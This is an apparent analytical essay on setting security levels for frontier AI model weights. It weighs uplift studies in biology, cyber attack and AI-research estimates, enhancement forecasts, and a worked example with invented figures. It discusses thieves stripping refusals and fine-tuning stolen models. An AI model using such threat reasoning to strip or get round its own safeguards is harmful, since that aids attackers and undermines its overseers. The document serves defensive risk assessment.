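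For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic tested people with more training and used a stricter marking scheme. It asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Graders used a 96-point scale and also checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. According to *Section 2*, a third party's notes on Anthropic's report, protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. The control group scored 0.27, and the model scored 0.68 when it worked alone as an agent. This was a clear improvement, but a typical protocol still had several failures that would each have ruined the procedure.

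In a second trial, people with doctoral training used the same model to try to construct catastrophic scenarios. All their plans had critical shortcomings, as did those the model produced alone, but experts using the model consistently produced largely feasible plans. The model seems to have saved time for people who already had the necessary judgement, but not to have given that judgement to others.

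The evidence from Mythos 5.1 complicates this slightly. In a defensive exercise, Anthropic paired biologists with AI specialists and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. The teams with plant-disease specialists scored marginally higher than the teams of generalists, but with only five teams, the ranking means little. Graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. The result still matters for judging the risk of theft, because a criminal group or a small state may be able to hire general biologists but not the few people who specialise in a particular weapon.

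Anthropic's newest trial, of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, also shows both progress and persistent weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's estimate that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Both are guesses about what people would have done otherwise, and results from a control group would be better evidence. No report has yet scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but doubts that this kind of trial would give advance warning of a model that crosses it.

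Among the recent studies from outside Anthropic, the largest uplift was on work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several AI models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although those experts had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes per question.

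Giving people the right document seems to have removed much of the benefit of AI. On one set of virology tasks, both groups received the key scientific paper, and the novices with AI scored 53 percent while those without it scored 58 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper already provided what AI would have helped with most, but they also report problems with the instructions and some refusals on that set.

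### Why planning and laboratory results differ

A model can write most of a plan by itself, but it can't do the laboratory work. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text. Anthropic also warns that even a protocol with a perfect score would leave a significant gap between writing it and carrying it out.

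Mistakes can also do more damage in a laboratory than in a graded plan. A plan that gets 70 percent of the points right can score 70 percent, but one serious laboratory mistake can ruin weeks of work. Novices are less able to notice such mistakes. In tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, including guessed quantities, while others carried them forward.

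People don't always use models as well as they could, either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the novices using them. On a molecular biology set, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while novices with access to AI scored 25 percent. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although photographs of an experiment might have helped a model find the problem. People who used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

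Some of the apparent disagreement may come from differences in participants and models. Anthropic's later trials used people with doctorates and models from 2026, while Hong and colleagues studied novices with models from mid-2025. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of the same size with a 2026 model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on paper carries over to the laboratory.

### How closely the tested models resemble a thief's copy

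A thief would remove the model's refusals, give it tools, and possibly train it further on the dangerous task. The studies cover different parts of this process. The table lists the main reasons each result might underestimate or overestimate the harm a thief's improved copy would make possible.

| Study | Version of the model | Why the result may be too low | Why it may be too high |
|---|---|---|---|
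| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | Commercial models with safety classifiers off | Older models without special training; users had only four hours of instruction in AI | Researchers supplied the laboratory and materials |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | Public models with their usual safeguards | Some refusals; people made poor use of the models | No physical work |
| Future of Life Institute, on the Claude Opus 4 trial | Safeguards removed | At most two days to work | Graders marked plans only |
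| Anthropic, Mythos Preview protocols | Refusals removed; search and research tools added | No special training in biology described | Carrying out the protocol is difficult even for experts |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 expert sessions | Earlier version with refusals removed; similar tools | The model still refused occasionally | Experts contributed their own knowledge |

Every result in the last column except the first is also too high for another reason, because nobody had to build anything.

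Hong and colleagues turned off safety classifiers, which removes the filters around a model but leaves its trained refusals in place. They warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate or as an estimate of what models could do with extra scaffolding and tools. The safeguards may have mattered less than one would expect, since 89.6 percent of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

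Anthropic's trials come closest to testing the model a thief would have. Their main omission is fine-tuning on the dangerous task. That may matter little for a model like gpt-oss, whose gains in biology came mostly from removing refusals and adding web browsing, but a stronger model could gain more from fine-tuning. Anthropic already said in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, and a thief with the weights would have the model without those safeguards.

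### Combining an uplift result with a measured improvement

Suppose a developer has an uplift study of its current model and has separately measured what fine-tuning adds. In the example, fine-tuning raises the model's score from 35 to 60 percent, a factor of 1.71. Multiplying the success rate in the uplift study by 1.71 may not reliably predict what people could do with the improved model.

Multiplying a success rate by 1.71 can give an impossible prediction. In the laboratory trial, 68.8 percent of the people who used AI models succeeded at growing cells, and 1.71 times that is 118 percent. People who fail because of clumsy hands or contaminated samples will keep failing with a better model, so the success rate levels off below 100 percent.

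Multiplication can also give a number that is far too low. Consider the protocols with 18 possible critical failures. If each failure were equally likely and independent of the others, the chance of a protocol with none would be

(1 − 6.6/18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.03 percent with Claude Opus 4.6, and

(1 − 4.3/18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.7 percent with Claude Mythos Preview.

Reducing the average number of failures by about a third makes a flawless protocol 27 times as likely. If fine-tuning then reduced the average to 2, the chance would rise to about 12 percent. Real failures are not equally likely or independent, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the chance of success can rise once a model makes few serious mistakes.

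Multiplying can also count the same improvement twice. If the uplift study used a version of the model without refusals, its result already includes the benefit of removing them. If the example model scores 55 percent in that version and 60 percent after extra training, the developer should add only the effect of that 5-point gain.

A better method is to run the same uplift study with several models of different strength and see how people's success changes with the models' test scores. Call this relationship u(s), the chance that someone in a given attacker class completes the harmful task using a model with test score s. The expected extra harm from a theft is then

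N × [u(s_stolen) − u(s_open)] × H,

where s_stolen and s_open are the scores of the stolen model and the best open-weight model after the attacker has improved them, N is the number of people or groups who try, and H is the average harm from a success.

Suppose models that score 20, 35 and 50 percent on the written test lead to success for 7, 10 and 12 percent of novices. Continuing the curve to 60 gives about 13 percent for the improved stolen model. If an open-weight model reaches 26 percent for the same money, its users succeed about 8 percent of the time. The theft therefore adds 5 percentage points, and if 20 groups tried, it would lead to about one additional success. With an internet-only control group that succeeds 6 percent of the time, the developer would have put the difference at 7 points and overstated the effect of the theft by 40 percent. (All these success rates are invented.)

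This curve comes from models that differ in general ability, whereas a thief may have trained the stolen copy narrowly. Training on questions that resemble the test can raise the score without making the model correspondingly more useful in a laboratory. A developer can find out how much the training helps only by letting some trial participants use the maliciously fine-tuned version. The developer could do this often in two-day planning trials, and occasionally run a laboratory trial to check how much results improve when plans do.

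The uncertainty in the uplift study also makes the estimate uncertain. For the core tasks in the laboratory trial, the pooled analysis put the ratio of success with AI to success without it at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6 percent, this gives a success rate with AI of 4.5 to 15.5 percent, before accounting for a thief's improvements. A developer should use this whole range in the estimate. N and H are even harder to estimate, especially for attacks that have never happened.

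### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, testers can have the model attack an isolated copy of real software and see whether the attack works. Some of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 were based on Firefox and other real programs. Testers don't need a group of novices, because someone who knows little about hacking can leave much of the work to the model. Repeating the same attacks after malicious fine-tuning therefore shows directly what a thief would gain.

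For mass attacks, it is roughly right to multiply the harm by the improvement in the success rate. With a 5 percent success rate, the crime syndicate in the earlier example could afford to break into about 4,900 systems. If fine-tuning doubled the rate to 10 percent at little extra cost, it could break into about 9,800. This estimate fails when the syndicate runs out of vulnerable targets or when defenders learn to recognise the attack. It also doesn't apply to a single well-defended target, where one failed attempt may raise the alarm.

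How much harm a break-in does depends on whether the victim notices the intruder, has backups, and can keep working, and on whether the attacker can turn access into money. A test network without active defenders will make a model look more dangerous than it is. Defenders can also use similar models to find and fix the same flaws, so the harm from a stolen model depends partly on how quickly they do so. A developer should therefore trust its estimate of how many attacks would succeed more than its estimate of the damage.

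Comparing the stolen model with open-weight models matters more in cybersecurity than in biology, because open-weight models can already build some working attacks. The useful measurement is how many more systems an attacker could break into with the stolen model than with an open-weight model on the same budget.

### AI research

A stolen model that is good at AI research would cause a different kind of harm, because the thief would use it to speed up a rival AI programme, which might then build dangerous systems sooner or with less care. An amateur would gain almost nothing from this, because AI research needs large numbers of chips and skilled staff. The relevant thief is a state or company that already has both, so a trial with novices wouldn't usefully measure the risk.

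The best evidence comes from the companies that already use such models. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at research tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate the work. METR accessed the model through Anthropic's ordinary interface and received some information from the company, which could review and edit the summary.

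A separate METR report drew on much more internal information. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In September, Anthropic had said of both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 adds that the model remained far from able to replace the company's researchers. METR's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's September statement, since 1.9 is below 2 and the estimate came later. But the estimate is too uncertain to show that Anthropic is safely below a doubling. Mowshowitz objects to the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 does not reach its threshold for automated research.

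A rival that stole the model wouldn't gain the full factor of 1.9, because any serious rival already uses AI. Suppose its own models speed up its research 1.5-fold and the stolen model would speed it up 1.9-fold. In six months with the stolen model, the rival would do 11.4 months' worth of unaided research instead of 9, a gain of 2.4 months. If the stolen model gave a 3-fold speed-up, the gain would be 9 months. The 1.9 figure also reflects Anthropic's chips, staff and internal tools, so a rival with fewer chips would probably gain less.

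Improving the stolen model also has a limited effect on the rival's overall speed. If the model can speed up half of the research work and fine-tuning makes that half twice as fast, the whole programme becomes only

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/2) ≈ 1.33

times as fast. Even if that half took no time at all, the programme would be only twice as fast, because people would still have to do the rest and wait for experiments to run. A larger gain requires a model that can take over more kinds of work, so a developer should test whether fine-tuning and scaffolding extend the range of research tasks its model can do, as well as how quickly it does them.

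How much harm a faster rival would cause is largely a political judgement. It depends on how far ahead the developer is, how careful the rival would be, and what the rival wants to do with the improved model. A state, or a company working with one, is more likely to steal the model than an ordinary company, which would have to hide it from its customers, most of its staff and the courts.

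## Choosing the security level, the margin and the date of the next test

After estimating how much harm a thief could do with an improved copy of the model, a developer has to use the estimate to choose a security level, decide how much future improvement to allow for, and set a date for the next test. Most of the inputs are uncertain, and a developer that dislikes the result can easily adjust them afterwards. It should therefore write down its assumptions before it runs the tests.

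### From attackers to a security level

A developer can apply the improved-capability rule in six steps:

1. List the attackers who might steal the model or end up with a copy. RAND's five classes are a good start, with a separate entry for an insider who sells the weights or posts them online.
2. Give each attacker an improvement budget, including staff, chips and data as well as money, and a period in which to use it.
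3. Estimate what the stolen model could do by the end of that period. Run the experiment for the smaller budgets and extrapolate for the larger ones.
4. Do the same with the best open-weight model, and estimate how much more harm the attacker could do with the stolen one.
5. Compare the added harm with a limit set in advance, and require the lowest security level that keeps out every attacker above the limit.
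6. Set a date for the next test, and name the events that would bring it forward.

The developer repeats this for biology, hacking and AI research, and uses the highest level that results.

Someone has to decide how much added harm is too much. In 2023 Anthropic defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. This definition sets the size of the harm but not the acceptable probability. A usable limit might be that no theft may raise the probability of such an event by more than 1 in 1,000 per year (an invented figure).

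RAND doesn't attach probabilities to its security levels, so the procedure treats each class of attacker as either kept out or not. That is good enough for harms a society can absorb, such as a series of break-ins. For a possible pandemic, even a 5 percent chance of theft may be too much, so the developer has a reason to choose one level higher than the procedure indicates.

### What a 6-fold margin covers

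In its 2023 policy, Anthropic measured the safety margin in effective compute, which is roughly how much computing a developer would have needed to train the same model if its methods had never improved. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* quotes a similar definition from Epoch AI. If a company trains with three times as much computing and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through general measures of ability, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

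The unit is convenient because companies already plan their training runs by the amount of computing they will use. But a general measure can miss a jump in one dangerous skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score, for example, rose far more than its coding score.

Anthropic aimed to make its tests give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger, and to repeat them at every 4-fold increase. Suppose the danger begins at 600 units, so the warning comes at 100. A model at 99 units passes, and the company may continue training to nearly 400 before it tests again. By then the margin has shrunk from 6-fold to about 1.5-fold (600/400).

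Suppose someone steals the model at 400 units and applies a 5-fold enhancement that the testers had not included. The copy performs like a model with 2,000 units, more than three times the dangerous level. The same enhancement would take any model above 120 units past that level.

Anthropic had a narrower purpose for the margin. It made the margin larger than the test interval so that training could safely continue during testing. The tests were supposed to include the best known enhancements that cost less than 1 percent of training, and Anthropic would also repeat the tests every three months. The margin therefore had to cover only enhancements that the testers missed or that nobody had invented yet. But most of the enhancements surveyed in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* gave gains of more than 5-fold, so missing one could be enough to use up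 the margin. Those gains came from favourable benchmarks and might be smaller on a dangerous task.

The survey recommended that policies like Anthropic's include a "safety buffer" for future improvements. Anthropic had already written that more dangerous models might need tests at every doubling of effective compute, or a larger margin to allow for progress in post-training. In the example, testing at every doubling would leave a 3-fold margin, still less than the 5-fold enhancement. The margin has to be 4 × 5, or 20-fold, to leave room for that enhancement after a 4-fold interval.

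If Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated a model already on sale, its 2023 policy required it to stop offering the model to new customers and review existing uses. It could do nothing similar with a stolen copy, which a thief could keep improving for years.

The margin therefore has to cover the period in which the copy would be more dangerous than the free alternatives. Open-weight models currently lag by roughly 4 to 10 months, depending on the test, but that is an average for general and hacking ability. The period could be much longer for a model with dangerous knowledge of biology if open-weight developers filter such material out of their training data. A year seems a reasonable minimum for planning, with more time for models that have unusual knowledge.

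### How far to trust forecasts of later gains

To set such a margin, a developer needs to know how much a fixed set of weights will improve in a year. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They were thinking of leaked, stolen and open-weight models, whose users keep finding better tools and training methods for the same weights.

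They collected 19 enhancements published between May 2020 and October 2023 and estimated the compute-equivalent gain of most of them on an "average task". They also guessed how well each one would combine with earlier ones of the same type. By October 2023, their running totals were 169-fold for better fine-tuning data, 161-fold for choosing between solutions, 45-fold for prompting, 44-fold for scaffolding and 16-fold for tools.

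Multiplying these totals would give a gain of about 860 million, which is absurd because the methods overlap. Lifland and colleagues therefore counted the largest gain in full and raised each of the others to a successively smaller power, starting at 0.6 and multiplying by 0.6 each time:

169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13 ≈ 45,000.

Fitting a line through the totals over time gave growth of about 10-fold a year. The 0.6 behind that estimate was a guess, and with other values they considered defensible, from 0.3 to 0.8, growth ranged from about 4-fold to 40-fold a year. The table applies those rates to Anthropic's margin.

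| Yearly gain from enhancements | Time to use up a 6-fold margin | Time to use up a 1.5-fold margin | Margin needed for a 4-fold test interval and one year of later gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 15 months | 3.5 months | 16-fold |
| 10-fold | 9 months | 2 months | 40-fold |
| 40-fold | 6 months | 6 weeks | 160-fold |

Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the 10-fold figure too seriously, and there are good reasons to agree. It rests largely on the same favourable benchmarks and old models as the 2023 survey. Some of the later methods also used over a hundred times as much computing at run time, which a thief has to pay for on every attempt. The gains also have a limit, since no enhancement would make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

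*Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives a later estimate of about 4-fold a year, which is highly uncertain because it rests on very few data points. It compares successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, so it probably includes improvements to the main training run, which a thief can't apply to a finished model. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the required computing every eight months. That is about 2.8-fold a year, and the estimate has the same problem.

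These forecasts show that new enhancements could plausibly use up a 6-fold margin within about a year, but they are too weak to establish whether a particular model needs a margin of 16-fold or 160-fold. A 160-fold margin would also be very burdensome. Anthropic's current policy illustrates normal progress with a 9-fold yearly rise in effective compute, and at that rate a 160-fold margin would require the higher security level more than two years before a model became dangerous.

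A developer can get a better estimate by taking one of its own models that it tested a year ago, applying the best current tools and fine-tuning within a thief's budget, and running the same dangerous task again. The rise in the score shows how much a year of new methods added to fixed weights. Lifland and colleagues recommended experiments of this kind, which hold the model fixed and measure performance directly, over further refining their own forecast. A stronger model may gain more or less from next year's methods than an older one gained from this year's, so the developer should repeat the experiment with several old models and use the range of results.

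### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, except the budgets for classes 2 and 3, which are RAND's figures for a theft. A company has spent $200 million training a model that breaks into a simulated company network in 30 percent of attempts. The company keeps its models at SL2 and moves any model that succeeds in at least half of attempts to SL3.

The company considers three classes of attacker and assumes each has a year to improve the model. It leaves out class 1, which can't afford to run the model for long, and class 5, which it assumes has a comparable model of its own. It tests budgets of $10,000 and $1 million by fine-tuning both its own model and the best open-weight one, then extrapolates the results to $30 million. The experiments cost about $2 million, or 1 percent of the training cost. The company then adds an allowance for a year of new methods, based on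 how much such methods improved its older models.

Before seeing the results, the company decided that a theft by any one class must not lead to more than five extra serious break-ins over the year. For simplicity, it treats the test score as the chance of success against a real target. This probably overstates the chance, because real networks have defenders.

| Attacker | Improvement budget | Share of training cost | Stolen model after a year | Open-weight model after a year | Serious attempts | Extra break-ins |
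|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | $10,000 | 0.005% | 38% | 31% | 20 | 1.4 |
| Class 3 | $1 million | 0.5% | 64% | 44% | 40 | 8 |
| Class 4 | $30 million | 15% | 82% | 76% | 50 | 3 |

The current-capability rule leaves the model at SL2, because it scored 30 percent. The improved-capability rule requires SL3, because class 3 exceeds the limit and class 4 does not. States could do more with the stolen model than criminals could, but they could do nearly as much with the open-weight model.

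If class 4 attackers would make 100 serious attempts instead of 50, the theft would lead to six extra break-ins by that class, and the model would need SL4. The required level would change even though the model had not, and the company has very little evidence for either estimate of the number of attempts.

The allowance for new methods also affects the choice of security level. With today's methods alone, class 3 would reach 52 percent with the stolen model and 41 percent with the open-weight one. That difference means 4.4 extra break-ins, just under the limit, so the company would keep the model at SL2 if the other classes also stayed below the limit. A company that fine-tuned its model carefully but didn't allow for new methods during the thief's year with it would therefore choose the same level as one that did no fine-tuning.

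When plausible assumptions lead to different security levels, as they do here, the company should start on the measures for the higher level that take a long time to put in place while it looks for better evidence, because canceling a building project is easier than recovering stolen weights.

### How long a higher level takes, and when to test again

Anthropic published its ASL-3 security requirements in September 2023, having already started on some of the measures, and first applied the standard 20 months later, in May 2025. It might have finished sooner if a model had needed the protection earlier. ASL-3 is also a modest target, at or slightly below SL3.

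Protection against states would take longer. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post, gives the personal view of the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite of the company's policy. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching, within two years, the capabilities that called for such protection. The employee saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting models so much that the effect would be similar.

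Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a group of about 40 people who wanted US companies to be able to adopt SL5 within three years. By March 2026, the technical side of the group had grown to 100 people, and Thiergart and colleagues were still aiming for 2028 or 2029. The US think tank IFP proposes a two-to-three-year programme led by the government. It argues that the United States is years away from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, even if national security depended on it. Full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

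All of these sources have a reason to stress how long the work takes. The task force and IFP want it to begin now, and the Anthropic employee was defending the decision to drop a commitment. A detailed construction schedule from a company that had tried to reach SL4 would be better evidence. Still, the estimates fit RAND's judgement that some of the measures may take years.

If effective compute rises 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a 6-fold margin gives a little under ten months' warning. If the model passes the warning point just after a test, about seven and a half months go by before the next one, and the company has just over two months left. Ten months would be enough to finish and switch on an SL5 system that needed only the final six months of work, but two months would not. Even ten months would be too short to build an SL5 system from scratch.

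A developer should therefore use a forecast to decide when to start building protection, and tests to decide when to switch it on. IFP makes a similar case for preparing SL5 as an option. Having it ready doesn't by itself slow research, and the developer can postpone the most disruptive restrictions until a model needs them.

The date of the next test depends on the remaining margin and the time it takes to activate the next security level. If new training and methods would use up the margin in nine months, and activation takes six, the company has to finish the next test within three. That can be tight. Anthropic missed a three-month deadline for one round of tests under its first policy. Under its current policy, it publishes a risk report every three to six months.

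The company should run the next test earlier than scheduled after events such as a large rise in effective compute, a much better fine-tuning method, or a new closed model that could serve as a teacher for the old one. A new open-weight model is also a reason to test early, because it may allow the company to lower the security level.

### When the required level is out of reach

A company may find that its model needs SL4 when its security is only at SL3. Outside reviewers place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so both would be in this position today with any model that needed SL4. A company in this position has several options, which it can combine.

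The company can delay training, which is the only choice that prevents the dangerous weights from existing before it can guard them. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep serving customers with its existing models during it. OpenAI showed in August 2026 that a short pause is possible when it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

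OpenAI reported great cost and delays from the new security requirements. It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, which weakened one of the usual objections to a pause. But OpenAI could put the missing controls in place over weeks or months. A company waiting for a new building or a new kind of chip might have to stop for years, and Anthropic argues that the least careful developers would then set the pace. That argument is weaker for a delay of a few weeks, because so short a delay is unlikely to change who leads the field.

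Delaying only the release does less to prevent theft, because a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist, whether or not customers have access. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing the release of others. This limits misuse by customers, but it protects the weights only if the model also runs on fewer machines. Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. That claim is about what the model might do on its own and has little bearing on theft.

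A company can also keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people use them, which is probably the quickest option for a model that already exists. It can take the weights off most of its servers, store them on an isolated network, and run the model only for a small group. IFP suggests that small government-backed sites could receive models whose importance became clear only after training. Restricting use reduces revenue, but this matters less for some of the most sensitive models. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of a model that can automate AI research to come increasingly from work inside the company.

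Restricting access to the weights works only if the company finds every copy. RAND warns that a thief can still steal a less secure copy, however well the company guards the main one. The people who keep their access also remain a risk, so a company that can't yet reach SL4 shouldn't assume that a short access list protects the weights as well as SL4 would.

If the company hasn't started training, it can leave the most dangerous material out of the data. This works better for biological weapons than for hacking, so it would have done little for the model in the worked example. It doesn't help with automated AI research either, since that is the ability the company wants.

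The remaining choice is to go ahead and say openly that the protection falls short. Its main justification is Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an early version of this idea, which METR published in 2023. Under that version, a company could continue in some circumstances if it had exhausted other ways to prevent the risks from its competitors, but it would have to tell its staff, board and state authorities that its own development was no longer safe.

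The Anthropic employee now thinks this version relied too much on the tests. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company in that position can honestly say only that it doesn't know how high the risk is, which is unlikely to persuade governments to act.

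Under Anthropic's current policy, if the company considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks from other developers, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public. If that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the decision.

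Anthropic has also replaced its fixed security requirements for future models with public goals. GovAI notes that Anthropic itself says missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on the company. By April 2026, Anthropic had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects and replaced it with more detailed goals. A company can launch such projects without making any model harder to steal. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change from requirements to goals broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

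Openness lets outsiders respond but doesn't stop a thief, so it is best added to the other choices, with a date by which the company expects to reach the security level. For a gap of a few weeks, a pause seems clearly better. For a gap of several years, the company should at least keep the model on isolated machines with few users. If that is impossible, it has a strong reason not to train the model.

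### How the procedure fails

Weak elicitation makes the conclusions of every later step too optimistic. The clearest sign is that someone else gets a much higher score from the same weights, perhaps with a free scaffold or a longer run. A developer can often see the problem earlier, because the score is still rising when the testers run out of time or tokens. The developer can also give a second team the same budget and a reward for beating the first team's result. If the second team beats it easily, the original estimate was too low.

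A company can also choose the budget that gives the answer it wants. This is most tempting when the required level is out of reach, since admitting that a model needs SL4 would mean stopping or breaking a promise. The Anthropic employee reports that when the company tried to prepare for levels above ASL-3, its risk assessment seemed to come under distorting pressure. Outsiders should be suspicious if a company sets the budget after the tests, gives no reason for it, or reports a result just below the limit. The company can reduce this suspicion by publishing the budget before the tests and showing which level it would reach with a third of that budget and with three times as much.

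Risk reports can easily leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's current policy requires its reports to cover every model it has released, and any model used only inside the company if it poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones from automated research or from acting against the company's wishes. An internal model that was better only at biology might therefore stay out of the reports until its release. Anthropic can include such a model voluntarily, and may protect it well even if it doesn't, but then readers of the reports wouldn't know. OpenAI handled Astra better in this respect, because it announced the danger and strengthened protection of the weights before release.

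The simplest check is to compare the list of tested models with a list of all the weights on the company's servers. The second list should include unfinished versions, small distilled models and any copies that testers have deliberately made more dangerous. Nobody has justified the security level of any file that appears only on the second list.

A security level may also have stayed the same for too long if the last test was done before the latest major open-weight model or fine-tuning method came out. If a company only ever raises its levels, its staff will come to see the restrictions as pointless and look for ways around them. In 2023, Anthropic allowed for lowering levels if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved.

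Finally, a company can meet the requirements without becoming much harder to steal from. The Anthropic employee thinks the push for ASL-3 focused effort on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the network, and may have drawn attention away from less exciting security work. The limits were probably worth adding, but a thief looks for the weakest point. If outside testers keep getting in through ordinary mistakes, such as old passwords or forgotten servers, the company hasn't reached the level it claims.
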